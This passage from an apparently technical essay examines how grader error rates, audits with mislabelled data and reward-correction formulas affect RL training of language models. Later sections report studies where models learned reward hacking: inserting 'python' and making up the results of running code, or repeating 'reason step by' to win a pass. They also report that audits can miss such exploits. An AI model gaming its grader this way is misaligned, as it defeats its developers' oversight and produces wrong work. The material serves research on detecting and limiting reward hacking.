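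Apart from sampling noise, two graders with the same t are always ranked correctly, but the measured gap between them is smaller than the true gap. A grader with f at 20% and t at 95% would have a measured rate of 70%, only 5 points above grader A. Chance alone typically moves each of these measured rates by about 3 points from one audit to the next.

Medical researchers have found comparisons to be more robust than this. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated pairs of tests judged against an imperfect reference. They found that, in a realistic setting, the bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities can be fairly small. It was large only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. Odds ratios were more distorted,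 even with uncorrelated errors.

Their real data show that a comparison between two tests can be nearly right even when the estimated rate for each test is well off. They compared two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, using examination under a microscope as the reference. When they treated the microscope as perfect, the estimated specificities were 78.3% and 81.5%. Allowing for its errors raised these to 91.0% and 94.1%, but the difference between them barely changed, from 3.2 points to 3.1. The microscope misses some infected patients, so when a test correctly detected one of them, the result was counted as a false positive. Since the two tests detect infection at fairly similar rates, this lowered their estimated specificities by about the same amount.

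The formula for graders is consistent with this. The comparison is safe if few "bad" labels are wrong, or if the graders pass similar shares of good outputs. An audit of rare hacks usually doesn't meet the first condition, so the developer has to check the second.

Correlated errors can also mislead a developer when two graders are equally good. Suppose both have f at 5% and t at 95%, but the second grader's mistakes overlap with the auditor's as much as mistakes overlapped in Kohli's panel of judges. The measured rates are then 65% for the first grader and 25% for the second, and the developer would choose the second only because it resembles the auditor.

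### How J sets the pace of learning

If a grader's errors are random, the chance of a pass depends only on whether the output is good or bad. A good output then earns an average reward of t, and a bad one earns f. The difference, t − f, is Youden's J, the average extra reward for doing the task properly.

Rad and colleagues worked out what this implies for GRPO. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the expected advantage of a good output over a bad one is J ÷ σ. If p is the share of the model's outputs that are bad, then in their simplified model

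rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, bad outputs die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, there is no consistent change. In experiments on Python tasks, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

In the main example, label errors lower the audit's estimate of J from 0.90 to 0.30. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of bad outputs late in training is proportional to 1 ÷ (J × time). A developer who believed the audit would therefore expect training to take three times as long to reach a given accuracy, and might discard a good grader.

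However, the measured J can still rank graders correctly. If v is the share of outputs labelled good that are truly good, then

measured J = (w + v − 1) × J

The multiplier does not depend on f or t, so it is the same for every grader tested on the same outputs and labels, as long as the label errors are independent of the verdicts. Here it is 0.33, which lowers grader B's J from 0.50 to 0.17, still below A's. The bad share of rewarded outputs, q, also ranks the graders correctly, at 2.05% for A and 2.28% for B, although that gap is no larger than the sampling noise. When labels are doubtful, a developer should therefore compare graders by J instead of f.

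Two graders with the same J can still train models of different quality. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Rad and colleagues set J to 0.3, models scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives. Models trained with clean rewards scored 20.8.

It also matters how the errors fall within a group of outputs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a design where errors affect a whole group at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all the good outputs in a group fail and, independently, a 5% chance that all the bad ones pass:

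- In 90.25% of groups neither happens, and the signal is correct.
- In 9.5% exactly one happens. Every output gets the same reward, so the group has no effect.
- In 0.25% both happen, and the signal is reversed.

The average signal is 90.25% − 0.25% = 90%, the same as J for independent errors. But in Gupta and Joshi's experiments, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing only 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

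Researchers disagree about whether a low J also reduces a model's final accuracy. Rad and colleagues predict that it only delays learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by adding random grader errors while training two small models on school mathematics problems. The accuracy gap remained even when the models made many more attempts at each problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that the prediction assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Many developers use such a penalty, and under it a lower J reduces final accuracy.

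### Correcting rewards with the wrong error rates

If a developer knows f and t, a simple formula can undo the average effect of random errors. With r as the grader's original reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail,

corrected reward = (r − f) ÷ (t − f)

Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 version of this by Cai and colleagues, called backward correction. With this correction, good outputs earn 1 on average and bad ones earn 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The rewards for a pass and a fail differ by 1 ÷ J, so an audit that understates J makes the difference too large.

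| Rates used in the formula | Pass | Fail | Gap | Average for good outputs | Average for bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: f = 5%, t = 95% | 1.06 | −0.06 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Measured: f = 65%, t = 95% | 1.17 | −2.19 | 3.4 | 1.00 | −2.02 |

With the measured rates, a good output receives on average about 3 points more reward than a bad one, when it should receive 1 point more. The model still learns in the right direction, but each update is about three times as large as it should be, as if the developer had tripled the learning rate. The effect of each grader mistake on the reward grows by the same factor. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, that penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward.

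In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) use the same formula and prove that wrong error rates only rescale the update. They also show that standard GRPO cancels the correction, because dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale. Their method therefore either skips the division or divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without grader errors.

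When El Mansouri and colleagues added random errors with a J of 0.1 to the rewards, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics was 48% without the correction and 56% with it, compared with 74% when the rewards were clean. The correction fixes the average reward but cannot recover the information lost to noise.

#### Where the error rates come from

El Mansouri and colleagues avoided the problem of rare bad outputs by making their own. For their calibration set, they took 20% of the dataset, about 1,494 problems with correct answers, and corrupted half of the answers by changing numbers or, in programming tasks, adding bugs. Most labels should be right because the researchers knew which answers they had changed.

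For the mathematics grader AceMath-7B-RM, this gave a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%, so J was about 0.59. Correcting with these rates raised one model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. The gains were smaller with a programming grader that passed 53% of bad programs, where one model improved from 9.0% to 10.5% and another from 8.55% to 8.68%.

These error rates are still uncertain. The researchers calculate that the estimate of J for AceMath could be off by 18% because of the sample size alone. The 2.0% could also understate the rate during training, because corrupted answers, like planted hacks, may be unusually easy to reject.

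Cai and colleagues also describe a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate, 1 − t. Gupta and Joshi explain that the correction sends about 10% of the answers rejected by a rule-based grader to a small language model to find correct ones. When the grader wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

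The forward correction is vulnerable to label errors when most of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong and the grader rejects them all, along with 50 of the 1,000 correct ones. If the small language model checked every rejected answer and erred 2% of the time, it would recover 49 of the 50 correct answers and wrongly accept 180 of the 9,000 wrong ones. The estimated false-negative rate would be 229 ÷ (950 + 229), or 19%, instead of the true 5%.

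### When the model can repeat the hack

The calculations so far treat a grader's false positives as random. The grader in the main example passes 5 of 100 hacks, which could happen in two ways. If every hack has a 5% chance of passing, hacking earns an average reward of 0.05 and honest work earns 0.95, so training discourages hacking. If 5 of the 100 hacks use a trick that always works, that trick earns 1.00, which is more than honest work. In both cases, f is 5% and J is 0.90.

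Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference with a grader whose errors they controlled. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models started at about 20% accuracy. In some runs the grader made random mistakes, and in others it passed any output that contained a certain word or came close to the right answer.

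| Grader's error | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Randomly passes 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Randomly fails 50% of right answers | 84.1% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6% |

The word "Certainly" did limited harm because the model could put it in front of an ordinary solution. Once nearly every output passed, though, the reward did little to improve the model. The model began to get the word "python" into its outputs by writing code and making up the result of running it, so the reward reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

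To predict which phrases would cause this, Egashira and colleagues calculated each phrase's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to outputs containing the phrase. It is negative if the phrase tends to appear in wrong answers. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases. Four of the results show that a phrase's frequency and its conditional advantage both matter.

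| Phrase that earned a pass | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but one ruined the model while the other only limited its improvement. With "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions and gave no answer. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model stopped using it. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

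An audit that understates f can make such a flaw look harmless. Before training, a grader that passes every output containing "reason step by" would have a false-positive rate of roughly 13%. Auditors who miss 80% of successful hacks and 5% of the others, as in an earlier example, would report about 3%. If training raised the true rate to 50%, they would report 17%. Auditors who missed every output with the phrase would report zero both before and after training.

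A perfect grader can limit the damage if the developer uses it often enough. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, models that would have stalled improved almost normally. In the "python" runs, they had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases, the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

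The programming experiment that produced the 2,821 disputed programs, reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), had a much milder result. After 400 steps, the models trained with the extra MBPP+ tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks than those trained with the original tests. The upper confidence limit was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable gap.

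The wrong programs did not become more common during training either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last, a change small enough to be chance. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase, although the test for one of them would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

Two of Zhang's findings help explain why. Before training, the models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, so the tests were rewarding existing mistakes. A wrong program that passed also earned the same reward as a correct one, so when both appeared in a group, the reward did not favour the wrong one. But in about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so on those tasks the reward did favour the rejected programs.

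Leaky tests may also have done some harm that doesn't show up in the average. On new tasks whose original tests were known to be leaky, the model trained on the original tests finished 1.6 points behind. Zhang treats this as tentative because five tasks accounted for most of the gap and a second model showed the opposite difference. The experiment also used small models and short programming problems, so it isn't strong evidence that leaky tests are safe for agents that can search for new hacks.

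### Does the rate matter if the pattern matters more?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Egashira and Zhang's results support this, since a grader that randomly passed half of all wrong answers did little damage, while one that passed every answer containing a particular word could destroy a model. How well the reward corrections work also depends on the structure of the errors. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes. They found no test of either correction against a false positive that the model could learn to trigger.

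So a developer cannot tell from f alone whether training will go well, even if f is measured perfectly. But the developer still needs correct labels to find the pattern. Only 5 of the 193 apparent false positives in the main example are hacks. A developer who read 20 of the 193 at random would have a 58% chance of seeing no hacks, and might wrongly conclude that the grader has no exploitable weakness.

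The developer also needs an accurate rate to notice when a model starts to exploit the grader. If f rises from 5% to 20% during training while the other quantities stay the same, the measured rate rises only from 65% to 70%. With perfect labels, the change would be obvious, because the developer would see the grader pass 20 of every 100 hacks instead of 5.

A success rate for each trick is more informative than an average over all hacks, because how reliably a trick works can affect whether a model adopts it. When Egashira and colleagues changed their grader so that "python" earned a pass only half the time, the model no longer exploited it and learned almost normally. At 80%, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. In the main example, a trick that worked all five times would have a measured success rate of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 48%. The developer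 would need to test more examples of that trick to tell whether it works half the time or every time.
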